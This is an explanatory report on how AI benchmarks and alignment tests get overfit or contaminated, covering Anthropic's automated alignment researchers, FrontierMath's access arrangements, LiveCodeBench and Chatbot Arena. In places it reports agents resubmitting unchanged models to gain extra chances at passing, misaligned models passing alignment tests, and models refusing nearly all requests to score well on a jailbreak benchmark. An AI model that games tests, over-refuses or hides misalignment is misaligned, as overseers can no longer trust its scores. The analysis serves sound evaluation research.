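Safety training can also make a model less useful, so the team rejected methods that significantly lowered scores in general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* says that the agents' fixes did not degrade capabilities, but scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods passed because the check used only 200 questions, too few to reliably detect falls smaller than about 11 to 13 points. The first version of the paper, Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated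 Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, described capability as preserved, which the team changed to "largely" preserved in the later version.

### What happens with only one benchmark to optimise

To test whether using several benchmarks had helped, the team had one group of agents optimise only for Open-Prompt-Injection. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On the two parts of Tensor Trust, which these agents were not optimising for, it closed −11.9% of the gap on one, meaning the model got worse, and 2.0% on the other.

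On InjecAgent, however, the same method closed 69.4% of the gap. If the team had tested only on its usual hidden benchmark, it would have concluded that the method worked generally. Optimising on one benchmark can produce a narrow method, and testing on one hidden benchmark can fail to reveal that.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks had a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark. Each team made progress on its own benchmark, with the median agent's best method closing 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap. The researchers then tested each team's winning method on three other measures, two of resistance to jailbreaks and one of willingness to answer harmless requests. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for every team.

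A single jailbreak benchmark also rewards a model for refusing everything. On HarmBench, one of the three, methods the team rejected for refusing too often closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods it accepted. At worst, a model answered only 6% of harmless requests. Using several benchmarks of harmful requests would not necessarily prevent this, because a model that refuses everything does well on all of them, so the team needed a separate check on harmless requests.

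### Why selecting on a test differs from training on it

The researcher Matt MacDermott argues that choosing a model by its test results is not just a slower way of training on the test. Developers might question this if agents can exploit any test they optimise.

MacDermott imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model, meaning one whose goals match what its developer intends. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a small change to a misaligned model that fails would let it pass without making it aligned.

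If the developer trains the model to pass the test, training will probably make that small change. The model will then pass, but the chance that it is aligned will still be about 10%.

Suppose instead that the developer uses the test only at the end, throws away any model that fails and tries another idea at random. Of 100 models, 10 are aligned and 9 of those pass. Another 90 are misaligned, and 9 of those pass too. The probability that a passing model is aligned is therefore

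(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5, or 50%.

MacDermott compares this with trying to find a French speaker by asking strangers to translate a sentence. The test works well if the strangers haven't seen the sentence beforehand. If a poster around the corner shows the sentence and offers a large reward, people who speak no French will look up the answer.

The benefit depends on how much more likely an aligned model is to pass than a misaligned one. In the example, an aligned model is nine times as likely to pass. The table shows how likely a passing model is to be aligned when the test is weaker or aligned models are rarer.

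| Share of candidates that are aligned | Aligned models nine times likelier to pass | Aligned models twice as likely to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 18% |
| 1% | 8% | 2% |

With a weak test and few aligned candidates, selection still doubles the odds, but a pass says very little.

Retesting the same candidates can also remove most of the benefit. Testing many fresh, unrelated candidates does no harm in MacDermott's example, because each one that passes has the same 50% chance of being aligned. But if the test's errors are random and a misaligned model can take it ten times, it will pass at least once with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. An aligned model will almost certainly pass at least once. The chance that a model with at least one pass is aligned therefore falls from 50% to about 15%. The agents who resubmitted unchanged models were trying to benefit from these repeated chances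 to pass.

Feedback between rounds causes a different problem, because an agent that sees its scores can design the next candidate to do better on the test, whether or not it is better aligned. If this raises the pass rate of misaligned candidates from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned falls from 50% to 25%, and at a 90% pass rate the test is useless. Similarly, the UK's AI Security Institute expects that when people review the work of automated researchers, the remaining mistakes will mostly be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

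The candidates may also succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, either every idea on the list works or none does, and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that they all work. If one model fails and the next passes, the two results cancel out, and the chance that the second model is aligned is still 10%. A developer who reports only the pass would make it look like 50%.

The August study used tests in both of MacDermott's ways, roughly as training and as selection. The agents designed each new method in response to their scores on the optimised benchmarks, which is close to training on them. The agents developed these methods without scores from the hidden benchmark, so when the team used it to choose among them, that was close to pure selection.

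Developers cannot withhold everything that might reveal misalignment. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, argues that ordinary training objectives already include many signals related to alignment, and that some are more useful for training than withheld. Experiments in 2026 also found that a withheld measure can become less accurate when developers train a model on a different one.

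In one experiment, Chen and colleagues did optimise for the audit itself. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data that would improve the Petri score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. Anthropic describes this as nearly matching its production models, but the true difference may be larger because the 65% was chosen as the highest of more than 50 scores on the same test.

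## FrontierMath: private questions and repeated scoring

The agents in Anthropic's study could not read the hidden benchmark because one team controlled both the agents and the files. Anyone who tests commercial models has to hide the questions from the companies that make the models, but may need those companies' money to write good questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, faced both difficulties with FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems.

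Epoch launched FrontierMath in November 2024, when older suites such as GSM8K and MATH could barely distinguish the leading models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the original 300 problems, of which leading models solved fewer than 2%. These problems make up Tiers 1 to 3 and range from hard undergraduate questions to exploratory ones for a graduate student. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news outlet, describes how Epoch added the harder Tier 4 in 2025. The problem writers, mostly professors and postdoctoral researchers, each spent several weeks on research and condensed the result into one question with an answer that a program can check. Epoch wrote on its website that AI might not solve some of these 50 problems for decades.

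### Who paid, and what OpenAI could see

The FrontierMath paper first named OpenAI on 20 December 2024, in a line thanking the company for its support. The same day, OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. A post the following month, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, objected that many of the mathematicians had not known about the connection. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and had instructions not to email about them or work on them in online editors. The post argued that most believed only Epoch would run the test.

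According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions for all but 50, which Epoch was still finalising, and would receive only the problems for those. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly, but could have told contributors that an AI company was paying, and admits that it did not do so systematically.

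The withheld set therefore came too late to check o3's 25% score, which came from OpenAI's own test on 180 problems. Epoch's lead mathematician wrote in January that he personally believed the score, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen. Epoch later measured lower scores for o3. Epoch suggests that OpenAI may have used more computation or better software around the model. The two organisations also used different sets of problems.

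Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Several people who replied to the post thought this agreement did not address the main danger, because a company can keep such a promise and still use the problems to choose between methods. A developer with its own copy can score hundreds of small experiments and keep whatever works, whereas an occasional score from Epoch measures how good a finished model is. The post repeats, without evidence, a second-hand report that OpenAI used the problems for validation, but the objection holds even if that report is wrong.

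By the time of GPT-5.4, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, the arrangement was as follows.

| Part | Private problems | Problems OpenAI has | Solutions OpenAI has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

No other developer has this access. Epoch has since started a separate suite of unsolved problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page for that suite, it offers the programs that check solutions to anyone who pays, and commits not to give any one organisation exclusive access. This rule is better because, although a developer can still optimise for the test, its rivals can do the same.

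### Scores on accessible and withheld problems

If OpenAI's models had an unfair advantage on the problems OpenAI holds, they should score higher on them than on those withheld from it. Epoch has published this comparison for three models.

| Model | Part | Accessible to OpenAI | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, two runs combined | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
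| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems OpenAI had never received. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* concludes that GPT-5.2 Pro shows "no evidence of over-fitting". That is correct, but the result doesn't rule out over-fitting. The most likely reason for the gap is that the 20 withheld problems happen to be easier for AI. If so, exposure to the other problems could have raised the models' scores on them considerably and still left those scores lower than the scores on the withheld problems.

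The scores of other companies' models on the same split would settle this. Suppose a Google model, which has had no access to any solutions, scores 30 points lower on the 28 problems than on the 20. Difficulty would then explain a 30-point gap for an OpenAI model. If the OpenAI model's gap were only 15 points, the 15-point difference between the two models would need another explanation.

On Tiers 1–3 the gap is reversed, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems for which OpenAI had the solutions. Because the withheld set has only 53 problems, the standard error of the difference is about 7.5 points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly −5 to +25. Epoch rightly says the difference is not statistically significant. But a withheld set this small can't reliably detect a 10-point advantage, which would be worth knowing about.

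### Fourteen months to saturation

When Tier 4 came out in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. GPT-5 Pro later reached 13%, GPT-5.2 Pro 31% and GPT-5.4 Pro 38%. Meanwhile, OpenAI's tests had turned up more errors in the problems than expected. Epoch AI began a review in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged suspicious problems and mathematicians checked them. In May 2026, Epoch reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

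The corrected version came out in June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 deleted ones, or 42% of the original 350. Tier 4 lost seven problems and now has 43, of which two are public. Because the problems were secret, outside mathematicians could not read them and report errors, so many errors survived for a year and a half. OpenAI could read most of the problems and was well placed to notice the errors.

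On the corrected Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%), including the last one that no earlier model had solved. Jay Pantone, who wrote that problem, said that AI had previously looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. At least one model had now solved each problem, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

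### Who runs the model

A tester who keeps the questions private still has to show them to the model. Epoch normally sends each problem to the developer's servers without the solution. The developer then has the text of the problem, at least briefly, and whether anyone stores or reads it depends on the developer's rules. Some companies offer business customers an agreement to keep no record of their requests, but the tester has to trust them to honor it.

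Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that when GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy were new, Epoch could use them only through the developers' web apps, so it entered the problems by hand. All 48 private problems, including the 20 that Epoch withholds from OpenAI, passed through the servers of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Nothing suggests that any of these companies kept them. But "withheld" here means only that Epoch did not give OpenAI the problems for its own use.

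A question without its solution was of little use to a developer when no model could solve it. As models improve, a developer can run a strong model on the question many times and take the most common answer as probably right. Withholding only the solutions, as Epoch does for 53 of the problems in Tiers 1–3, therefore gives less protection every year.

Testers can avoid the developer's servers if the model's weights are public. Epoch ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through another company, Fireworks, "for data security". Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* page reports that so many requests failed there that Epoch settled for a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3. For models with secret weights, *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that bring the model and the questions together in a secure computing environment,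 but adds that companies are often unwilling to share weights. The remaining option is to give the developer everything and let it run the test, as OpenAI did for o3.

Payment from a developer can also compromise a tester's independence. xAI paid Epoch to evaluate Grok 4. Epoch says it kept full editorial control, and it published Grok 4's low score of 2% on Tier 4, which is some evidence of that.

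Models with web access have also found answers to published tests online while taking them. Epoch allows web searches on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished and mathematicians look things up too. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one Tier 4 problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author had not known about. The search made the problem easier than the author intended, but it did not expose the test.

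### Canary strings, encrypted files and unlearnable releases

Most test builders lack the resources to run every evaluation themselves, so they publish their questions and try to keep them out of training data with less restrictive measures.

A canary string is a long random code that the builder puts in every test file, with a request that developers exclude any document containing it from training data. The code can also help detect whether a model was trained on the test. A code of 32 hexadecimal digits has 16³², or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values, so a model that outputs it has almost certainly trained on text that contained it. That text may have been a discussion of the canary with no test questions in it. Anyone who copies a single question to a forum will probably leave out the code, and filtering for the code would then miss that copy.

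Encryption keeps the plain text away from web crawlers. The builder can publish the password beside the file for people to use, because crawlers generally won't decrypt it. This works until somebody posts a decrypted copy.

GPQA used both methods, and neither helped when the Soofi consortium deliberately downloaded the questions under the label "train". These methods protect a test from careless collection, but not from someone who wants the file and misunderstands its purpose.

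Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing questions in a form that a model can answer but not learn from. When a model reads a question, each layer computes and stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token. To begin its answer, the model needs only these stored numbers and one internal state from the last token of the question. Ordinary training, however, requires the tokens themselves, because the model learns to predict them. The test builder would therefore publish the stored numbers and the correct answers, and keep the wording of the questions secret.

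Each model stores these numbers in its own format. The proposal is to compute them with a widely used "anchor" model and translate them for other models with a mathematical mapping. Other researchers have had some success transferring internal states between models, but a score obtained this way would partly measure the quality of the translation. The files are also large. An older 7-billion-parameter model needs about 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens, though compression might reduce this to 350 megabytes.

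Secrecy is not guaranteed either. Attackers have reconstructed text from stored keys and values, and although this works much less well on newer designs, a test has to stay secret for years. A determined developer may not need the text, because the answers are public and it could probably train a model to give the right ones after loading the stored numbers. This is not the standard procedure that the proposal guards against. The proposal also hides errors from outsiders as thoroughly as a private test does, and FrontierMath shows how many errors a test can have. It would be most useful against accidental exposure on simple question-and-answer suites, where canaries and encryption are weakest because people copy the questions.

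### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

Like the agents in Anthropic's study, a developer can overfit to questions it never sees. The amount of damage depends on whether the developer uses the score from one test to decide what to test next.

Start with models that the developer fixed before seeing any scores. If the tester draws *n* questions at random, the probability that one model's score differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2*e*^(−2*n*ε²), a result known as Hoeffding's inequality. For *k* models, the probability that at least one score is that far off is at most *k* times as large. Setting 2*k* · *e*^(−2*n*ε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives

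ε = √(ln(2*k*/δ) / 2*n*).

With probability at least 1 − δ, all *k* scores are within ε of their true values. The table gives ε in percentage points for δ = 0.05.

| Questions | 1 model | 100 models | 10,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (Tier 4) | 21 | 32 | 40 |
| 500 | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| 50,000 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.1 |

The number of models has little effect on the error bound because it appears inside a logarithm. On 500 questions, testing a hundred models instead of one raises the bound by only 3 points. The number of questions matters much more. Tier 4 has so few that the bound guarantees very little about any single score, although this is the worst case and typical errors are smaller.

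The formula fails when the developer chooses each model based on earlier scores. Suppose a test has 500 yes-or-no questions, and somebody who knows nothing submits 100 sets of random answers. The sets score about 50% on average, and the luckiest gets about 56%. The guesser then reverses every answer in the sets that scored below 50%, so that each of the 100 sets is right slightly more often than wrong on these questions. Finally, the guesser submits the majority answer to each question. The small advantages add up, so this set scores about 64%, though it would score about 50% on new questions.

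That is an error of 14 points, which exceeds the table's limit of 9 for a hundred models. That limit applies only to models fixed in advance, and the guesser built the vote from the hundred models' scores. If a developer responds to each score in one of two ways, 100 scores can lead to any of about 2¹⁰⁰ models, and the formula has to cover all of them. Replacing *k* with 2¹⁰⁰ raises ε from 9 to 27 points.

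A developer who keeps every change that raised the score and drops every change that lowered it also accumulates gains that are due to chance, though less efficiently than by submitting random answers. No serious developer submits random answers, and doing so would fail on FrontierMath, where a random answer is almost never right.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

In 2015 Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed a way to reuse a held-out set many times. A program compares the model's score on the training questions with its score on the held-out ones. If the two are close, the program reports the training score, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out questions. If they differ by more than a threshold, it reports the held-out score with a little random noise added. It can do this only a fixed number of times before the tester needs new questions. A developer can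 therefore check models against the held-out set very many times, as long as few of the checks expose over-fitting.

Epoch could in principle do this with FrontierMath, using the accessible problems as the training set. But those problems would have to be as hard as the rest, and on Tier 4 they evidently are not. If the method treated this difference in difficulty as over-fitting, nearly every model would use up some of the budget.

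The Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Hardt published the same year, is for competitions. The leaderboard shows a new score only if that score beats the same competitor's previous best by a set margin. Suppose the margin is 5 points and the best score so far is 60%. If the next submission scores 63%, the leaderboard doesn't change, and the competitor learns only that the submission did not gain 5 points. If it scores 66%, the leaderboard shows the score rounded to 65%.

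This limits how much the competitor can use the scores to guide later submissions. The displayed score can rise at most 20 times between 0 and 100%, however many models the competitor submits. With 10,000 submissions, about 10⁶² sequences of displayed scores are possible, compared with 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, if every submission gets a yes or no. On a test of 50,000 questions, the earlier calculation gives a guarantee of about 4 points, apart from rounding, instead of 26.

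With 500 questions, the Ladder would guarantee scores only to within nearly 40 points. Test suites for language models often have a few hundred questions, so the Ladder would slow over-fitting without giving useful assurance. It also hides small gains and all losses, which is acceptable in a contest but not to Epoch's readers, who want a score for every model. And it can't limit over-fitting by a developer who has a copy of the questions and can score its own experiments.

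### What happened on ImageNet

Repeated scoring has sometimes done less harm in practice than this theory allows. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat all other programs on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), started a "deep learning revolution". For years afterwards researchers compared their models on the same 50,000 test photographs and built on the ones that scored best.

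For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht, Rebecca Roelofs, Ludwig Schmidt and Vaishaal Shankar collected new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new photographs but stayed in nearly the same order. A model that had been one point better on the old test was, on average, slightly more than one point better on the new one. If researchers had mostly been tuning models to quirks of the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most.

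Much of the fall probably wasn't due to over-fitting. Logan Engstrom and colleagues argued in 2020 that noise in the selection of the new photographs made them harder, and that correcting for this left a drop of less than 4 points.

This is good evidence that a field can reuse one large test for years and still rank its models correctly. The evidence is weaker for language models, because their training data may contain the test questions. FrontierMath's Tier 4 also has about a thousandth as many questions as ImageNet, so luck can affect its scores far more.

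### Saturation without leakage

A test is saturated when the leading models all score so well that it can no longer distinguish them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 suites and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private ones, although people often take rapid saturation as a sign that the questions leaked. A suite's age and size predicted saturation better. The researchers warn test builders not to rely on secrecy alone.

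Their measure compares the best score *s*₁ with the fifth best *s*₅, relative to the standard error of the difference:

index = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart, and 29 of the 60 suites scored 0.7 or more. The researchers calculated the standard error as though a suite with *n* questions had only √*n*, to stop a few very large suites from dominating the results. If the best model scores 90% on 500 questions and the fifth scores 85%, the index is 0.77, which they class as high saturation. With the real number of questions, it would be 0.003, or very low. Using the real numbers changed the order of the suites little, but fewer than a fifth stayed in the same class. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the count of 29 suites at 0.7 or more.

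The finding about secrecy is based on only four private suites. If two of them were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate among private suites would run from about 7% to 93%. The study found no evidence that privacy prevents saturation, but it could easily have missed a large effect.

Another reason to expect private tests to saturate is that models get better at mathematics. Keeping the questions secret only prevents a model from learning the answers in advance. If a model's true accuracy rises to 98%, an accurate test will show about 98%, and rival models will score about the same once they catch up.

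The index can be just as high when a test is too hard. When Tier 4 was new and the best model scored about 5%, a fifth-place score of 2% would have given an index of about 0.9. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that such a test can become useful again when models improve, as Tier 4 did.

The best evidence that Tier 4 was saturated mainly through ability is the score of a model whose developer had no privileged access. Claude Fable 5 solved 37 of the 41 private problems, although Epoch had given the problems and solutions only to OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra led it by three problems. OpenAI may have gained something from its copy, but it cannot have needed the copy to solve most of the problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems, whose solutions no training set could have contained.

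Comparing accessible and withheld problems is no longer useful here. With 40 of 41 solved, the two parts can differ by only one unsolved problem, whether or not there was a leak. A withheld set can help detect exposure only while models still fail many of the questions.

For Epoch's newest mathematics test, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026 (*FrontierMath Erdős*). A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. There are no solutions to keep secret at the start, but once someone publishes one, later models can learn it and that problem no longer works as a test.

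## LiveCodeBench and Chatbot Arena: new questions from a familiar source

A test builder who cannot keep questions secret can use questions written after the model was trained, since the model cannot have memorised their answers. LiveCodeBench takes such questions from programming contests, and Chatbot Arena takes them from its users. But the new questions come from the same contests and users as the old ones, so developers can still train for them.

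### Scoring a model on problems newer than its training data

Sites such as LeetCode and AtCoder regularly hold programming contests with new problems. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) contains 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024, each labelled with the date of its contest. A model is scored only on problems published after the model's cut-off, the date its training data ends. If the developer has not published a cut-off, LiveCodeBench uses the model's release date. The model writes ten programs for each problem, and its score is the share that pass all the problem's tests.

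Researchers can also use the dates to look for contamination, by comparing a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cut-off. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model solved LeetCode problems from May 2023 about 60% of the time but almost never solved those from September, when Jain and colleagues say it was released. GPT-4o's official cut-off is November 2023, and its scores fell on LeetCode problems published from that month on. Codestral, from the French company Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

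Harder problems probably don't explain DeepSeek's fall, because GPT-4-Turbo and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable drop over the same months, and scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable for nearly every model. The fall was limited to certain models and to LeetCode problems, which is what training on old LeetCode problems would produce. It was also far too large to be luck. The suite has about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so the monthly score of a model that solves 60% of them has a standard error of about 12 points.

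The evidence about Codestral is weaker. If the 511 problems were spread evenly over the months, the standard error of the difference between its two scores is about 4.4 points, so its 8.2-point drop could be due to chance.

### Dated tests in 2025 and 2026

Other researchers have since built tests with dated questions for more subjects. *LiveBench* (2024) introduced a suite of about 1,000 questions on mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Its builders draw on recent competitions, research papers, news articles and datasets, and aim to replace a sixth of the questions in each monthly update. By 2026 the suite had 21 datasets in seven categories, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores.

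Gradual replacement means that most of the questions are always a few months old. If the oldest are replaced first, training data that ends three months before the test could include up to half of them. The updates can also be uneven. The second update replaced 132 questions, all in mathematics.

*MathArena* (2025) tested over 50 models on 162 problems from seven mathematics competitions held in 2025. It found that models had made substantial progress, but that contamination had affected scores on earlier benchmarks.

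For software engineering, *SWE-rebench* (2025) describes a program that keeps collecting recent tasks from GitHub. Its builders run every model themselves, with the same prompts and the same simple agent software, so no developer can gain by choosing a more favourable setup. But they don't use the standard method by which some models call tools, so a model that works best with that method may score lower than in normal use. Even recent tasks can have the same unfair hidden tests as SWE-bench Verified, because they come from project histories.

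Developers do not always choose the newer tests. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) lists SWE-rebench and a similar suite, SWE-bench-Live, as ways to keep tasks current, but evaluates its own coding agent on three fixed suites, including SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned three months later. Fixed suites are convenient because developers can compare a new score with those already published.

### Weaknesses of dated questions

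Testers have to know when training ended, and developers' dates can be vague. Anthropic gave the Claude 3 models a cut-off of August 2023 and released them in March 2024. A tester who trusts the cut-off can use problems from the six months in between, more than 200 at LiveCodeBench's rate. But a stated cut-off often describes only pretraining, and a developer may fine-tune a model on newer material or update it without changing its name. The release date is safer, but a tester who uses it has no valid problems on launch day, when most people want to see a score.

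A new problem may also closely resemble an old one, so a later date guarantees new wording but not a new method. Suppose a contest in March asks for the longest run of days on which a shop's sales rose, and one in June asks for the longest stretch of road that climbs without a dip. A model trained on the March solution can solve the June problem by changing the variable names.

Another weakness is that each period has few questions. For a model with a true accuracy of 50%, a period with 50 problems gives a standard error of

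√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071, or about 7 points.

The 95% interval is therefore about 14 points either way. The table gives the standard error for other numbers of questions, assuming each answer is scored as either right or wrong.

| Questions | Number | Standard error at 50% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average MathArena competition | 23 | 10.4 points |
| A period with 50 problems | 50 | 7.1 points |
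| All seven MathArena competitions | 162 | 3.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench, September 2023 to May 2024 | 349 | 2.7 points |
| All of LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.6 points |

A tester can combine several periods, but a standard error of 2 points requires 625 problems, or 16 months of contests at LiveCodeBench's rate. By then, newer models will have trained on many of the early problems.

Difficulty also changes from one period to the next. LiveCodeBench partly controls for this by using the contest sites' difficulty ratings to sort problems and leave out the hardest. A tester can also compare a new model with an older one that cannot have seen any of the problems. Suppose the new model falls from 60% on old problems to 45% on recent ones, while the older model falls from 50% to 42%. Harder problems then account for about 8 points of the new model's fall, and the other 7 may be due to contamination.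 But with 50 problems in each period, the standard error of the 7-point remainder could be as high as 14 points. It would be smaller if the two models tend to fail on the same problems, but the tester would still need many more problems to detect less severe contamination.

### How Chatbot Arena works

Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena, gets both its questions and its marking from the public. A user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The operators assign each model *i* a strength π*ᵢ* so that it beats model *j* with probability

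π*ᵢ* / (π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*),

and choose the strengths that best fit all the votes. They publish the strengths as scores on a logarithmic scale, where a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the votes between two models.

Chatbot Arena has no fixed set of questions for developers to copy. In its published rules, the site, then called LMArena, described its stream of new prompts as a remedy for contamination (LMArena, 2025). However, the leaderboard became so influential that companies had a strong reason to train for it.

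In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million of these contests, called battles, between 243 models. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which had entered its own models and thought the site was showing them too rarely. They had an interest in the outcome, but also had access to prompts that outsiders could not see.

### Unequal access to the prompts

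When a company runs its own model for Chatbot Arena, it receives every prompt that users send to that model. Singh and colleagues used battle counts to estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Companies with more models on the site got more prompts, and the site also showed some models much more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model could appear in as many as 34% of a day's battles, compared with a maximum of 3.3% for a model from the startup Reka.

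Old prompts help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or about 9% if near-identical prompts are included. Users also tend to ask about certain topics. A published sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer.

To see how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same amount of training. Data from Arena battles made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the copies' respective training data. They compared each copy with Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o as the judge.

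| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while the score on MMLU's academic questions fell slightly. The researchers concluded that the gains were highly specific to Arena. The experiment shows that Arena data helps on Arena-like prompts, but MMLU is a poor test of whether it helps more broadly, because a model could get much better at writing helpful answers without learning more chemistry. Open-ended questions from a different group of users would have been a fairer test.

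Arena correctly objected that the experiment used a fixed set of prompts and no human votes, so it did not establish a 112% gain on the site. ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's, but that correlation was measured on existing models, and a model trained on Arena data might improve more in GPT-4o's ratings than in human votes. The data could still give a company an important advantage even if its effect on human votes were much smaller.

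Arena also disputed the share of data going to open models, which it put at 40.9%, not the roughly 9% in the study. Most of this difference comes from how "open" is defined. The study's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights but not everything else, gives 38.6%.

### Choosing among private variants

Companies could also enter several unreleased versions of a model under false names and then release only the one that scored best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 such variants from Meta before it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, 10 from Google in the first three months of that year, and none from academic laboratories. Arena replied that any developer could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024.

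The two sides also disagreed about how much private testing raises a score. The study reports a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena pointed out that these numbers depend on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

If the variants are equally good, calculation supports a figure closer to Arena's. Against evenly matched opponents, a score based on *v* votes has a standard error of about 347/√*v* points, or 11 points for 1,000 votes. The table shows how far, on average, the best score among equally good variants exceeds their true strength.

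| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues saw this kind of luck on the real site. They entered the same Cohere model twice, and it scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that can keep the better of two scores benefits from that error.

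This advantage shrinks after release because the luck in a variant's early votes doesn't carry over to new votes. If the site pools 3,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the bias remains, or about 8 of the 13 points for 27 variants.

The advantage remains even if the variants really differ. Two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, a difference that could partly reflect what Arena's users prefer. Arena sees helping developers find their best models as a benefit of the site. But a model chosen this way is the best for Arena's users, who may want different things from other people.

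In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, Arena said that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was one that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena then added the publicly available version. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response to *The Leaderboard Illusion* didn't address companies' ability to test dozens of variants and hide all but the best score. The study kept its main figures when it appeared at the NeurIPS conference.

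### Changes to the rules

In May 2025, if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena began marking the released model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 new votes. It also promised a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that the site had quietly stopped showing 205 models, although its code listed only 47 as retired.

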